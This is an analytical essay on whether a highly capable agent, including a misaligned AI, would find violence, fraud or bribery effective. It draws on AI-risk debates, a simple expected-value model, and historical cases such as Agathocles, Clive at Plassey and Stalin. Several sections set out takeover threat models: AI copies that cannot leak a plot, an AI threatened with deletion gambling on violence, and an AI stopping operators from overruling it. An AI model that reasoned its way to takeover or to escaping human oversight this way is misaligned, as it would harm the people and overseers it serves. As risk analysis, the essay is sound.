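# Would a highly intelligent agent find violence or villainy an effective way to reach its goals?

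## What the question asks

People get what they want mostly by work, trade and persuasion, and sometimes by killing, stealing, cheating or bribery. Moral philosophers, economists and political scientists have long asked when violent or dishonest methods are effective. Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence now ask the same about a machine far better than any human at finding ways to reach a goal. Many of them think a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended, would deceive or overpower people if that helped. Skeptics think people resort to violence and crime when they cannot think of anything better, and they expect a very intelligent agent to avoid both for purely practical reasons.

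The two camps can agree that murder and fraud are wrong. They disagree about whether murder and fraud work.

### An exchange on LessWrong

Both opinions appeared in rough form in the comments under Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. Muehlhauser, who then ran a research nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, was introducing a series on strategy and listed open questions for readers, including how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race. A commenter with the username SingularityUtopia answered several of them. The commenter wrote that AI posed no risk and that stupidity was the only danger. The commenter also claimed that scarcity causes all wars, so people could prevent an arms race just by spreading the word that technology would soon end scarcity.

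The argument about violence began when SingularityUtopia attributed Einstein's pacifism to his intelligence, though in the lines the commenter quoted, Einstein himself called it an instinctive feeling that owed nothing to theory. Another user, asr, offered two other explanations, and Einstein's example alone can't show which explanation is right. Pacifism might have little to do with intelligence, so that for every Einstein there is an equally clever but warlike scientist, perhaps John von Neumann or Edward Teller, both of whom worked on nuclear weapons. Or gentle people may tend to go into science, while clever people who are more aggressive go into finance, politics or the army.

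SingularityUtopia then asked asr whether violence was stupid or intelligent, and suggested that "intelligent violence" might be a contradiction, since people talk of mindless violence all the time but never of intelligent violence. In reply, asr said that English does have words for it, "ruthless" and "cunning", and gave the example of Stalin, an apparently smart man who worked hard, had an eye for detail, and was willing to have millions of people murdered.

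In the same reply, asr conceded that much violence today comes from impulsive, mentally ill or short-sighted people, but said this is because modern societies have worked hard to make violence a bad option. The answer would have been different before the twentieth century, asr said, but asr did not claim to know what it would be in the twenty-second, or whether clever people are on average more peaceful.

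SingularityUtopia also partly retreated, calling the argument thinking aloud rather than proof that violence declines as intelligence rises, and granting that Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had been cunning. But SingularityUtopia argued that the way Saddam and Gaddafi died showed their cunning was not intelligence, and that Stalin, if truly intelligent, would have arranged to have his body frozen for later revival. Another commenter replied that the proposal to freeze people dates from 1962, nine years after Stalin's death, and that SingularityUtopia seemed to call people intelligent when they made the decisions SingularityUtopia would make. Einstein and Alan Turing would also fail a test of intelligence based on survival.

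The objection about definitions is the most important one. If refusing violence is part of what "intelligent" means, then intelligent agents are peaceful by definition, and we learn nothing about what a very capable machine would do. One clever mass murderer, such as Stalin, is enough to refute the claim that intelligence rules out violence. But Stalin is no better evidence of a general tendency than Einstein was, and his example leaves open whether the murders got him anything he could not have gotten more easily by other means.

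### What counts as villainy

Ruthless or cunning acts are often nonviolent, so this report uses "villainy" to mean any serious wrongdoing toward others, such as killing, theft, fraud, blackmail or bribery, that an agent uses as a means to a goal. This excludes killing in a rage, because the killer isn't trying to achieve anything further by it and so it makes no sense to ask whether it worked. The alternative to villainy is the lawful route, which is the best an agent can do for its goal by work, trade, persuasion and agreement within the rules.

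Some cases are hard to place on either side of that line. A police officer who drags a burglar to a cell uses force, but few people would call it villainy, so the arrest is evidence that force can get results, not that wrongdoing can. A war of conquest is large-scale killing and theft, while a war of defence is not, but governments that start wars usually claim to be defending themselves. Influence can also be corrupt but legal. A company that hints to a regulator that a friendly official can expect a well-paid job may break no law, but it is buying much the same thing as a briber.

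Legality cannot settle these cases, because some agents write the laws. Much of the killing under Stalin followed official orders, and an agent with enough power over a legislature could make almost any theft legal before committing it. So the test has to be whether the conduct is seriously wrong by ordinary standards. People will apply that test differently in borderline cases, and their choices affect the answer. Villainy will appear to succeed often if they count every war and every well-placed political donation, but if they count only conduct that ends in a criminal conviction, they will be looking mainly at people who were caught.

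### Goals, scruples and means

People arguing about dangerous AI often fail to distinguish between what an agent wants, whether it has scruples (things it refuses to do however much it would gain), and whether wrongdoing would get it what it wants.

A woman raising money for a children's hospital sees a chance to defraud a rich donor. If she has scruples about fraud, she turns the chance down without working out the odds. If she has none, her kind goal does not protect the donor, because her choice depends on whether fraud would raise more for the hospital than honest fundraising, allowing for the risk of discovery. An agent that has no scruples and cares only about paperclips could equally always buy its wire peacefully, if buying wire yields more paperclips than robbing wire factories.

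The LessWrong commenters mixed these questions together. SingularityUtopia's claim that a clever paperclip-maker would come to see endless paperclips as senseless is about goals, while the claim that clever people can resolve conflicts without fighting is about means. Several of the replies dealt only with goals. Mitchell Porter pointed out that a calculator will solve an equation correctly even if the answer helps someone drop a bomb, and that whatever makes an AI prefer one thing to another need not resemble the priorities of an enlightened human being. He may well be right, but this doesn't answer someone who thinks violence is a bad way to pursue a goal such as making paperclips.

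### Two theses about intelligent agents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives a more careful version of Porter's point in *The Superintelligent Will*, which defends two theses that have framed much of the later debate. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include wisdom or kindness.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. Bostrom allows minor exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the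 objection that there may be moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them. He replies that an agent could be superb at choosing means and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those truths. Some people who are otherwise sceptical about AI risk accept at least part of this. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), responding to a list of claims from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to be sure of.

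An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps reach a goal, not because the agent wants it for its own sake. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent that survives can keep working toward its goal, so it has an instrumental reason to survive. It has similar reasons to keep its present goals from changing, to become more intelligent, and to improve its technology. It also has a reason to acquire resources, because matter and energy are useful for nearly anything. Yudkowsky's example, in the list that Caplan answered, is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Even if it hated no one, leaving people alive would mean giving up the paperclips it could make from the atoms in their bodies.

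Neither thesis settles which means are best. The orthogonality thesis is only about ends. Instrumental convergence comes closer, since it implies that nearly every agent has a reason to want resources that other people hold, but an agent could buy those resources. Bostrom writes that one can predict that an agent will pursue these intermediate aims, but not the specific actions it would take to achieve them. He mentions in a footnote that filing a tax return may be a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it keeps them out of trouble. An agent seeking resources would likewise have a reason to stay on good terms with the tax office, for as long as the tax office could cause it trouble. Leaving people alive would mean forgoing some resources, but the agent would have to weigh that against the resources needed to kill them, the risk that they win, and the loss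 of whatever they would have produced and traded.

Bostrom cautions that an agent competing with others of similar power may not benefit from seeking more resources, and he says the strategic considerations are not yet fully understood. In some cases, an agent would also gain by acquiring something like a scruple. Partners may refuse good deals with an agent they cannot trust, so it could benefit from making promise-keeping a final goal and letting others check that it has done so.

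None of this makes him confident that a machine would behave well. He grants that someone might set things up so that a pi-calculating machine gets its digits best by promoting human welfare. But if the machine later expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, it would turn on people at once. On this view, the machine's behaviour depends on how its options compare at a given moment, and that comparison is simple enough to write down.

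### When wrongdoing is the better means

Let p be the chance that an act of villainy succeeds, W the value to the agent of winning, F the value of its position after a failure, c the cost of trying, and L the value of the lawful route. Villainy is the better means when

pW + (1 − p)F − c > L

The agent's own goal determines all of these values, which for the pi-calculating machine are numbers of digits. Harm to the victims counts only if the agent cares about them. c is what the agent uses up on planning, weapons and bribes, whether or not it succeeds. F accounts for prison, retaliation or destruction, and for the loss of future partners. A swindler who succeeds but gets a bad reputation must also subtract the loss of partners from W. L is an average, because honest ventures can fail too. A scruple can lower the value of villainy, or it can rule villainy out before the agent compares any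 values.

Suppose that W = 100, F = 0, c = 10 and L = 60 (invented figures, for illustration). The condition becomes 100p − 10 > 60, so the chance of success must exceed 70%. At exactly 70% the two routes tie. At 60% villainy is worth 50 and the lawful route wins easily. Rearranging the inequality gives the threshold for any other figures, provided W is greater than F:

p > (L + c − F) / (W − F)

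| Change from the first example | Chance of success that villainy must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70% |
| Poor lawful route, L = 20 | 30% |
| Better lawful route, L = 75 | 85% |
| Excellent lawful route, L = 90 | 100% |
| Disastrous failure, F = −100 | 85% |

With these figures, each extra point on the lawful route (L) raises the threshold by one percentage point. Once L reaches 90, even a crime certain to succeed is no better than the lawful route. asr's remark about modern societies applies here, since police and courts lower p and make F worse, while a working economy raises L. Someone with no honest way to earn a living faces the 30% threshold in the table, and may turn to robbery without being any stupider than a neighbour who faces the 85% threshold.

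Greater ability raises p, because planning, deception and fighting are skills like any other. (Another commenter, gwern, cited military research in which recruits with higher IQs learned even basic combat skills faster and ended up better at them.) It also raises L, because a more capable agent earns more from honest work and strikes better deals. For example, villainy might have a 50% chance of success and be worth 40 to an agent, while the lawful route is worth 60. If the agent becomes much more capable and its chance of success rises to 80%, villainy becomes worth 70. The agent should then switch to crime if the lawful route is still worth 60, but stay honest if the same gain in ability has raised that route's value to 75. People who argue that a smarter agent must be more peaceful, or that it must be more dangerous, have usually considered how ability changes only one of the two routes.

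A more able agent also estimates its chances better. A man who thinks a crime has an 80% chance of success when the real chance is 50% expects to gain 70 but gains 40 on average, less than the 60 he could have made honestly. Much impulsive violence probably involves this kind of mistake. An agent with better judgement would give up such attempts and keep the worthwhile ones, so it might commit fewer crimes than a foolish agent but succeed at a larger share of them. The failures of people who misjudge their odds are therefore weak evidence about an agent that judges them well.

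If an agent is so capable that it would almost certainly succeed, p is close to 1, F hardly matters, and the comparison reduces to whether W − c is greater than L. This means the difference between what the agent could get by taking everything and what it could get from its best available bargain must be greater than c, what it loses in the taking. The difference is likely to be largest in a takeover, in which an agent gains control over others that they can no longer reverse, because afterwards it need not share with anyone.

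## The case that violence and villainy are poor strategies

People who expect a very capable agent to stay peaceful usually think that it would gain a great deal from honest work, or that seizing things takes far more effort and risk than plotters expect.

### Wages, property and law

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded the job-automation company Mechanize, makes an economic version of the case. In April 2024, he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he doubted any single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expected AIs with goals unlike ours to campaign for legal rights, then get jobs and trade their labour for property. He compared them to genetically engineered people, who might become much cleverer than everyone else but would, he thinks, mostly work within existing institutions.

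A paperclip-making AI of roughly human ability that can legally own property could rob a wire factory, but if the police caught it, they would switch it off and it would stop making paperclips. It could instead work for wages and buy paperclips openly. A more skilled AI would earn higher wages, so Barnett doesn't think that skill alone would push it into crime. A takeover needs allies, and each new ally might expose the plan. In a comment on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett added that everyone else would have a strong motive to fight back, including other AIs whose goals the takeover would hinder.

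Barnett thinks that agents with long-term plans, whatever their goals, want secure property and reliable contracts, so other AIs with such plans would see theft from humans as a threat to themselves. AIs also become obsolete, so one that helps take humans' savings sets a precedent that newer models could use against it. Young workers have a similar selfish reason to protect pensions, since they will retire too.

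Barnett concedes that property rights would not make an AI safe if it valued stealing for its own sake, because it would steal no matter how much it earned. He thinks such goals are rare among all the goals an agent could have.

But an AI with no interest in theft for its own sake can still gain from crime, because it can hold a job and commit crimes as well. A critic who debated Barnett on the same forum argued that an AI can get some paperclips without property rights and more with them, and might get even more if it also secretly starts a pandemic, since AIs don't fall ill. In the critic's example, the AI would double its wealth if the humans it does business with died, and it has a 40% chance of getting caught. If it starts with 100 and loses everything when caught, its expected wealth is 0.6 × 200 = 120 if it starts the pandemic, compared with 100 if it stays honest.

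Barnett replied that in the near future, while humans still control most of the physical world, a pandemic would cause a recession and a furious human response. Later, humans would be easier to harm, but there would be less reason to harm them. He compared them to hunter-gatherers, whom hardly anyone today has a reason to attack because they don't run governments or stand in anyone's way. The comparison fits badly with his view that people will retire comfortably on the capital they own. Hunter-gatherers are safe partly because they have little that others want. Robbery is most profitable when the victims are rich and physically defenceless, as retired humans would be.

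The two also disagreed about why most people obey the law. Barnett thinks crime is uncommon because it usually fails, and he gave students who cheat with ChatGPT as an example of what people do when cheating works. His critic thinks most people never seriously consider theft, because they want to look good to those they respect. On that view, societies can hire mostly honest police, judges and tax officials, who will punish cheats even when doing so is against their own interests. If nearly everyone obeyed only when it benefited them, somebody would have to watch the police as well. Neither offered data that could settle this, but the critic's explanation is the worrying one for AI, because the institutions Barnett relies on may depend on a human trait that AIs may lack.

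Other agents might also defend one another's property but not humans'. A group of AIs could agree to respect one another's holdings and divide up everything humans own. They have some reason not to, since they may become obsolete themselves and want the same protection, but they could adopt a rule that protects only outdated AIs.

Barnett's lawful route is also largely hypothetical, because AIs cannot currently own property or keep wages. An AI that escaped its owners would be in much the same position as a drug cartel, which uses violence partly because it can't take its disputes to court. This is one reason Barnett wants to give AIs rights, so his argument is partly a proposal for making the lawful route more worthwhile to them.

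Barnett does see some danger. In a 2023 comment, he described a future in which AIs do nearly all the work, people hand them real power, and the AIs' values drift until they stop obeying. He said this could end in human extinction and called it "somewhat likely", though he did not put it above 50%. When a critic quoted the comment to him about two years later, he said he still largely agreed with it, but he now distinguished between two ways AIs could gain power. He considered it unlikely that they would take power by force, though he gave no figure. He thought that people handing it over through legal and economic steps would probably be good or at least morally neutral.

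How well his argument works depends on how powerful the AI is. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) describes a continuum from powerless agents to agents that could easily take over the world. It puts Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer humanity. An AI in that middle range would probably fail if it attempted a takeover. Carlsmith also says that the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways, and that without this assumption the AI's choice becomes much more complicated.

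Barnett thinks peace might still be the better choice at the far end of the continuum, where takeover is easy. An agent that capable would get very rich lawfully, so the advantage of takeover over compromise may shrink as takeover gets easier. But it is hard to see how the advantage could vanish. An agent in full control of the world could let everyone go on working and trading as before and take a little extra for itself. Unless people produce less once they know their property is unsafe, control must be worth at least as much as the best bargain. Only the effort, losses and risks of taking control can then favour the bargain, and these are small for an agent that can take over easily.

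### Helpers and copies

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the need for accomplices is enough to stop most villains. In *Myth of the Lone Villain* (The Technium, 2012), he proposed that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Weapons experts told him that a lone attacker can kill several hundred people at most, and that machine guns and drones kill about as many people as fire, poison or sinking a ship. Larger massacres need more participants. The 19 hijackers of September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or about 150 each, and fewer if we count those who trained and paid them. The atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the Manhattan Project employed 130,000, or roughly one worker for every one to three deaths.

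Kelly's explanation is that powerful weapons need many people to build, test and operate them, and a project whose purpose is murder meets more resistance the more people it needs. The risk of exposure also grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose each helper has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, independently of the others. The plot then stays secret about 90% of the time with 10 helpers, about 37% with 100, and less than 1% with 500.

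But deaths per worker don't measure that resistance very well. Most people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were building a bomb, so they had no chance to object. Kelly's evidence also covers only killing, whereas a single hacker can rob people on several continents.

A more serious problem for Kelly's argument is that an AI could run copies of itself. Copies with the same goal would not decide independently whether to betray the plot. If one is willing to go along, the rest probably are too, so each extra copy adds almost nothing to the risk of a leak. In an update to his post, Kelly granted that cheap superhuman AI might replace a villain's hundreds of helpers and perhaps earn the money to fund the scheme. He answered that society could use the same AIs to detect and block it.

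That may be true, but it is a different argument. It relies on defenders being better equipped than attackers, whereas the original relied on human accomplices having a conscience or revealing the plan. We can't learn from a history of human massacres whether defenders will be better equipped. They may well have more computers and money, and once they catch one copy of the attacker, they can study it to predict how the others will behave. But if the defending AIs are also copies of the attacker, with the same goals, they might join it.

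### The isolated plotter

Secrecy also makes it hard for a plotter to find out what is going on. *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (Adam Elkus, The New Atlantis, 2023) argues this, using Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as its main example. Vladimir Putin planned the invasion largely alone and sidelined his military and policy advisers. He needed to know which Ukrainians would fight and which would collaborate, but informants, spies and senior officers told their superiors what they wanted to hear, and nobody had the power to contradict him. He badly misjudged how hard the Ukrainians would fight. Elkus also blames poor military planning and bad luck.

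He borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to mean everything that gets in the way of a plan, such as faulty reports, broken machines and, most of all, other people. He complains that in stories about AI takeover, only the humans encounter friction. Real people would try to cheat a scheming machine, as they already cheat other machines. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trick the pricing software into raising fares, and fake users generate many of the clicks that websites count.

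All this is a good reason to think an elaborate plot is less likely to succeed, though Elkus admits it doesn't decisively refute the takeover stories. But friction also hinders honest projects. In another of his examples, American public health officials failed to get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, even though their campaign was open and lawful and had vast resources.

Friction is a reason to prefer lawful means only if it hurts plotters more than people who act lawfully. It does in one respect, because plotters can't publish their plans and ask experts to find the mistakes. Putin also had subordinates who were afraid to bring him bad news, but any ruler or chief executive who punishes bad news can have that problem. Copies of an AI that shared a goal would have no reason to flatter one another. An AI also wouldn't have to isolate itself while it prepared. If an army used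 it to manage supplies, it would learn a lot about that army by doing its job.

### How rivals coexist

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a law professor, looks for evidence in biology and in conflicts between human groups. He argues that when powerful agents have conflicting goals, they usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring one another, and that a misaligned AI would probably do the same with us.

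His examples include gelada monkeys in Ethiopia, which let wolves wander near their young, even though the young would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents. Humans could exterminate bees but protect them because they pollinate plants. Divers swim away from jellyfish, and almost everyone ignores plankton. Criminal gangs and large companies often divide a market between them when a fight to the finish would leave them worse off.

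He thinks greater ability does not change the odds. A technology that let people kill whole schools of jellyfish might also let each diver kill only the jellyfish in the way, which would be less trouble. Ability can also make cooperation possible where it wasn't before. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, who suggests that people would gladly hire ants to work in small, dangerous spaces if they could talk to them.

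Most pairs of species in this survey never want the same thing, so their peaceful relations are weak evidence of what happens when both sides do. The relevant cases are those in which a much stronger party wants what a weaker one has. Humans have wanted rainforest land, for example, and Brennan-Marquez admits that many of the plants and animals living there are considerably worse off as a result. The survey also omits the species that humans have already wiped out, because it covers only our present neighbours.

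The friendlier examples depend on conditions that an AI might not meet. Geladas and Ethiopian wolves are fairly evenly matched. Bees are safe as long as pollinating crops without them is expensive. Brennan-Marquez imagines an AI that hires people to find rare orchids, but he also lists an army of orchid-hunting robots as an option. An AI that could build such robots cheaply would not need the people. Avoidance works only when there is somewhere else to go. A diver can choose another beach, but an AI that wanted most of the world's electricity would have to take it from us unless, as Brennan-Marquez suggests, it found a better way to generate its own.

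He is right that greater ability improves peaceful options as well as violent ones. But he would need evidence that both improve at the same rate to conclude that the odds stay the same.

Brennan-Marquez also argues only that an AI is unlikely to eradicate or subjugate us, and a lot of villainy falls short of that. He acknowledges that among gangs and cartels "violence and terror are often the norm". He treats domestication as an acceptable outcome, using the example of the Bengal cat, which no longer has to spend its energy looking for food. Other domesticated animals, such as battery hens, fare much worse. If an AI kept people as pets and they could never regain control, that would be a takeover even if it fed them well.

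Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, also reasoned from precedent, by collecting sets of past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. His estimate of the degree of control over the world that AI would gain was far higher than his estimate of the odds of human extinction. He calls these estimates rough and full of subjective judgements, but they tentatively suggest that Brennan-Marquez's argument is stronger about extermination than about control.

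### The evolved desire to dominate

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that the fear of AI takeover comes from assuming that machines are like us. The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the worry that AI could control our fate as humans now control the fate of gorillas. But humans and gorillas both evolved by natural selection, which tends to reward selfishness and aggression. An AI that did not evolve this way might be far more intelligent than we are and have no wish to dominate anyone.

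Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, thinks that AIs do undergo natural selection. Companies and armies compete, the systems that help them win survive, and he expects this to make AIs selfish. The essay accepts that there is competition but argues that dog breeding is a better comparison. Breeders prevent dogs that attack people from reproducing, so most dogs are friendly. AI companies likewise decide which models to release and rush to fix chatbots that behave dangerously. The essay acknowledges that breeding has limits, since dogs still bite sometimes, and cattle and pigs still fight for their lives after thousands of years of domestication.

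Even if the breeding works perfectly and an AI has no urge to dominate, it may still try to get control because control would help it do its job. If its owners ask it to keep a power grid running, for example, it may work out that the grid would fail less often if the human operators could not overrule it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, is sceptical of the arguments that AIs will seek power, but he describes the leading ones as appeals to instrumental convergence, which requires no inherited drive. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, warns that even if AIs gained vast power, we would need a further argument to show that humans would lose theirs.

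So an AI that lacks an evolved drive to dominate has one less motive to do so, but might still find it useful. An AI without our evolutionary history might also lack a restraint, if Barnett's critic is right that most people avoid crime because of an innate wish to fit in.

### Gambling on total control

An agent that tries to take over the world risks what it already has for a chance at everything else. The appeal of that gamble depends on how much the agent values the extra resources. For most people, a second million dollars matters less than the first. Economists call this diminishing returns. An agent with diminishing returns is risk-averse, so it would rather have half of a prize for certain than toss a coin for all of it.

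Suppose an agent can either keep a lawful share of the world's resources or attempt a takeover that gives it everything if it wins and nothing if it loses. If we ignore the cost of trying, F and c in the earlier notation are zero, and the takeover is the better choice when p > L/W. For an agent that values resources in proportion to their quantity, L/W equals its lawful share. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, quadrupling them only doubles their value, and a 1% share is worth √0.01 = 10% of the value of everything. An agent with a modest goal might gain nothing from holding more than 1%.

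| How value grows with resources | Chance needed with a lawful share of 0.25% | With a share of 1% | With a share of 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion | 0.25% | 1% | 25% |
| With the square root | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Not at all beyond a 1% share | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Bostrom's machine that only wants to count the grains of sand on one island belongs near the bottom row. Once it has the equipment it needs, it would be foolish to risk that equipment for the rest of the world. The paperclip-maker belongs in the top row, because its billionth paperclip counts for as much as its first. If it could lawfully get 1% of everything, it should accept a 98% chance of destruction for a 2% chance of getting all of it. Bales suggests that many AI systems might resemble the paperclip-maker, since more money usually helps achieve more of a goal, and that such systems might never feel they had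 enough.

This also helps explain a disagreement in the comments on Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Barnett had said that a law-abiding AI could buy a gargantuan number of paperclips. One commenter guessed that a powerful misaligned AI would value its best peaceful option at close to zero, partly because humans could not successfully commit themselves to sharing the future with it. Both could be right, because a gargantuan number may still be close to zero compared with what an AI could make from all the matter it could reach, and an agent in the top row cares only about that comparison.

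Even an agent with diminishing returns has little reason to avoid small crimes, because it values gains and losses almost in proportion to their size when the stakes are tiny compared with what it owns. If the square-root agent could commit a fraud that would raise or lower its wealth by a thousandth, it would need a chance of success just above 50%, practically the same as the paperclip-maker. Diminishing returns also don't deter a takeover that is easy and nearly certain to work. With a 25% share and a 99% chance of winning, the square-root agent should go ahead. The sand-counter might too, if controlling the island would make it slightly surer that nobody could interrupt the count.

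An agent that has nothing to lose will gamble on violence whatever the shape of its goal. If its owners are about to delete it, it gets nothing by obeying the law, so any chance of success makes violence worth trying. The same is true of an agent whose goal no peaceful bargain can partly satisfy. Brennan-Marquez mentions an AI that wants to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere. Nobody would sell it the whole planet, and getting only part of the planet would not advance its goal.

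## The case that an intelligent agent can use force, bribery and state power well

Most people who expect a capable agent to turn to villainy think it would do so only occasionally. The failures of the many burglars who go to prison and the many generals who lose unnecessary wars are weak evidence about an agent that waits for a good opportunity, picks a victim who can't hit back, and gets someone else to take most of the risk.

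In the invented example from earlier, a successful crime was worth 100, a failed one nothing, each attempt cost 10, and the lawful route was worth 60. Suppose an agent meets many opportunities for crime, and the chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If it takes every opportunity, it succeeds half the time and averages 40, which is less than the 60 it could have made lawfully. If it acts only when the chance is above 70%, it takes 30% of the opportunities, succeeds at 85% of those, and averages 75 on them. Someone who studied the average crime would conclude that crime earns less than the lawful route, but that is false for the agent that acts only when its chances are good.

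The benefit is modest, though, because the choosy agent averages 64.5 rather than 60 once we count the times it stays honest. If a single failure could end its career, it should be even choosier. The people in the examples below are famous largely because they won, so we can learn from their careers how force, bribery and public office work, but not how often they succeed.

### Cruelty at one stroke

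Niccolò Machiavelli, a former Florentine official, wrote *The Prince* around 1513. One chapter is about men who became rulers through crime. His main example is Agathocles, a potter's son who rose through the army of Syracuse, a Greek city in Sicily, to the city's highest office. He wanted to rule without owing anything to anyone, so he came to an understanding with Hamilcar, a Carthaginian general whose army was fighting on the island. He then called the people and the senate together as if to discuss public business. At a signal, his soldiers killed all the senators and the richest citizens, and he took over the city without any unrest. The Carthaginians later beat him twice and besieged Syracuse. He left part of his army to defend it, attacked Carthage's territory in Africa with the rest, and forced the Carthaginians to make peace.

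Machiavelli asks why Agathocles lived securely for so long after all this, when many other cruel rulers can't hold on to power even in peacetime. He answers that it depends on whether they use cruelty well or badly. A ruler uses it well if he needs it for his own security, does it all at once, and then stops, unless continuing would benefit his subjects, and badly if it starts small and grows. He therefore advises a usurper to work out in advance every injury he needs to inflict, inflict them together, and then hand out benefits a little at a time. Once people see that the killing is over, they can relax and begin to support him. If they expect more, he must always "keep the knife in his hand" and can never rely on them.

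Whether a ruler can end opposition by killing his enemies depends on how many new enemies each death creates. Suppose he kills 100 enemies, and every two deaths create one new enemy whom he must also kill. He kills 100, then 50, then 25, and stops after about 200 deaths in total. If every ten deaths create twelve new enemies, each round of killing is bigger than the last and he never finishes. A ruler who understands his society is more likely to know before he starts which of these will happen.

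The real Agathocles is a less tidy example. The historian Diodorus, who wrote the main surviving account more than two centuries later, describes further massacres years after the coup and says Agathocles abandoned his army in Africa. The peace left Carthage in control of western Sicily, but Agathocles ruled for nearly thirty years. It is less clear how much the massacre gained him beyond no longer needing the citizens' consent, because Machiavelli says they had already willingly given him the power he then seized by force.

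Machiavelli's other example, the professional soldier Oliverotto da Fermo, had a shorter career. He wrote to the uncle who had brought him up, asking for an honourable welcome in his home town for himself and 100 horsemen. After a banquet he led his uncle and the town's leading men into a private room, where hidden soldiers killed them. He then killed every opponent who could hurt him, reorganised the town's government and army, and within a year had become a danger to all his neighbours. But Cesare Borgia, the pope's son, lured him into a trap and had him strangled. Machiavelli thinks Oliverotto would have been as hard to remove as Agathocles if he hadn't let Borgia outwit him. An agent that could outwit everyone would not have this problem, but it would need to be sure that it could.

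### The price of a threat

Killing takes more effort and carries more risk than making a threat. A robber who gets a wallet by showing a gun doesn't have to fire it, so he attracts less attention and faces a shorter sentence if the police catch him. An agent that threatens people has to make the threat believable, but it only has to carry it out when someone refuses. If people refuse 2% of the time, it has to punish only one person in 50.

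A ruler can also threaten many more people than he could fight. Suppose he demands money from 1,000 people but has only enough men to punish ten. If everyone refused, each person would have a 1% chance of punishment, and most would probably risk it. But anyone who refuses alone is certain to be punished. Unless the 1,000 can make a secret agreement and trust each other to keep it, each has a good reason to pay.

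Rule by threat works only if people believe both that the ruler will punish them if they refuse and that he will leave them alone if they obey. Someone who expects to die either way might as well fight, which is another reason to stop, as Machiavelli advised. Rule by threat can also collapse quickly, because each person who refuses makes it safer for the next. Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled Romania for 24 years when protests broke out in one city in December 1989, and he fled the capital about a week later.

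### Buying a general

In 1757 Robert Clive, an officer of the East India Company, led about 3,000 men to victory over an army of about 50,000 after making a deal with one of its generals. The Company was a private British trading firm with settlements in Bengal. The army belonged to Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, who had captured the Company's base at Calcutta the year before. Clive had helped to retake it.

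Several of the nawab's commanders and bankers already wanted to get rid of him. Clive reached a secret agreement with one of the commanders, Mir Jafar, through the Company's agent at court. The Company would make Mir Jafar nawab, and he would pay it and its officers huge sums. Omichund, a merchant acting as a go-between, threatened to reveal the plot unless he got a share. Clive prepared two treaties, a real one and a false one that promised Omichund his money. When the British admiral refused to sign the false one, Clive had someone else sign the admiral's name.

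It was still a gamble, because Mir Jafar's messages were vague. Two days before the battle, Clive and most of his officers voted against attacking, but he changed his mind later that day. At Plassey on 23 June, Mir Jafar and two other commanders, who together led most of the nawab's army, stood aside while the rest fought. Rain soaked the nawab's gunpowder, and a cannonball killed one of his loyal commanders. Clive lost about 20 men. The Company gained about £2.5 million and Clive gained £234,000. Mir Jafar got the throne, and his son had Siraj ud-Daulah killed.

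The deal was cheap for Clive because the throne he offered belonged to somebody else. But bribery can be cheap even without this advantage. An army may be worth a fortune to its ruler, but a briber only has to offer its general more than he would get by staying loyal, plus something for the risk. A similar gap exists wherever people control things they don't own, such as when an official on a modest salary can approve a billion-dollar project.

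A man who has betrayed one employer may also betray the next. The Company's officials soon suspected Mir Jafar of dealing with the Dutch, and in 1760, after he had spent three years on the throne, they replaced him with his son-in-law. They restored Mir Jafar when they fell out with the son-in-law, who went to war with them and lost. By 1765 the Company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, but within another decade its costs had grown so much that it needed a loan from the British government. Parliament investigated Clive's fortune but let him keep it. The bribe therefore worked very well for Clive, who arranged it, less well for the Company, and badly for Mir Jafar.

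### Appointments, police and courts

Joseph Stalin's rise began with an administrative job, when the Soviet Communist Party made him its general secretary in April 1922. His staff came to control appointments throughout the party. Local party secretaries had a lot of influence over who went to party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the leaders, including Stalin. His position therefore came to depend indirectly on people who owed him their jobs.

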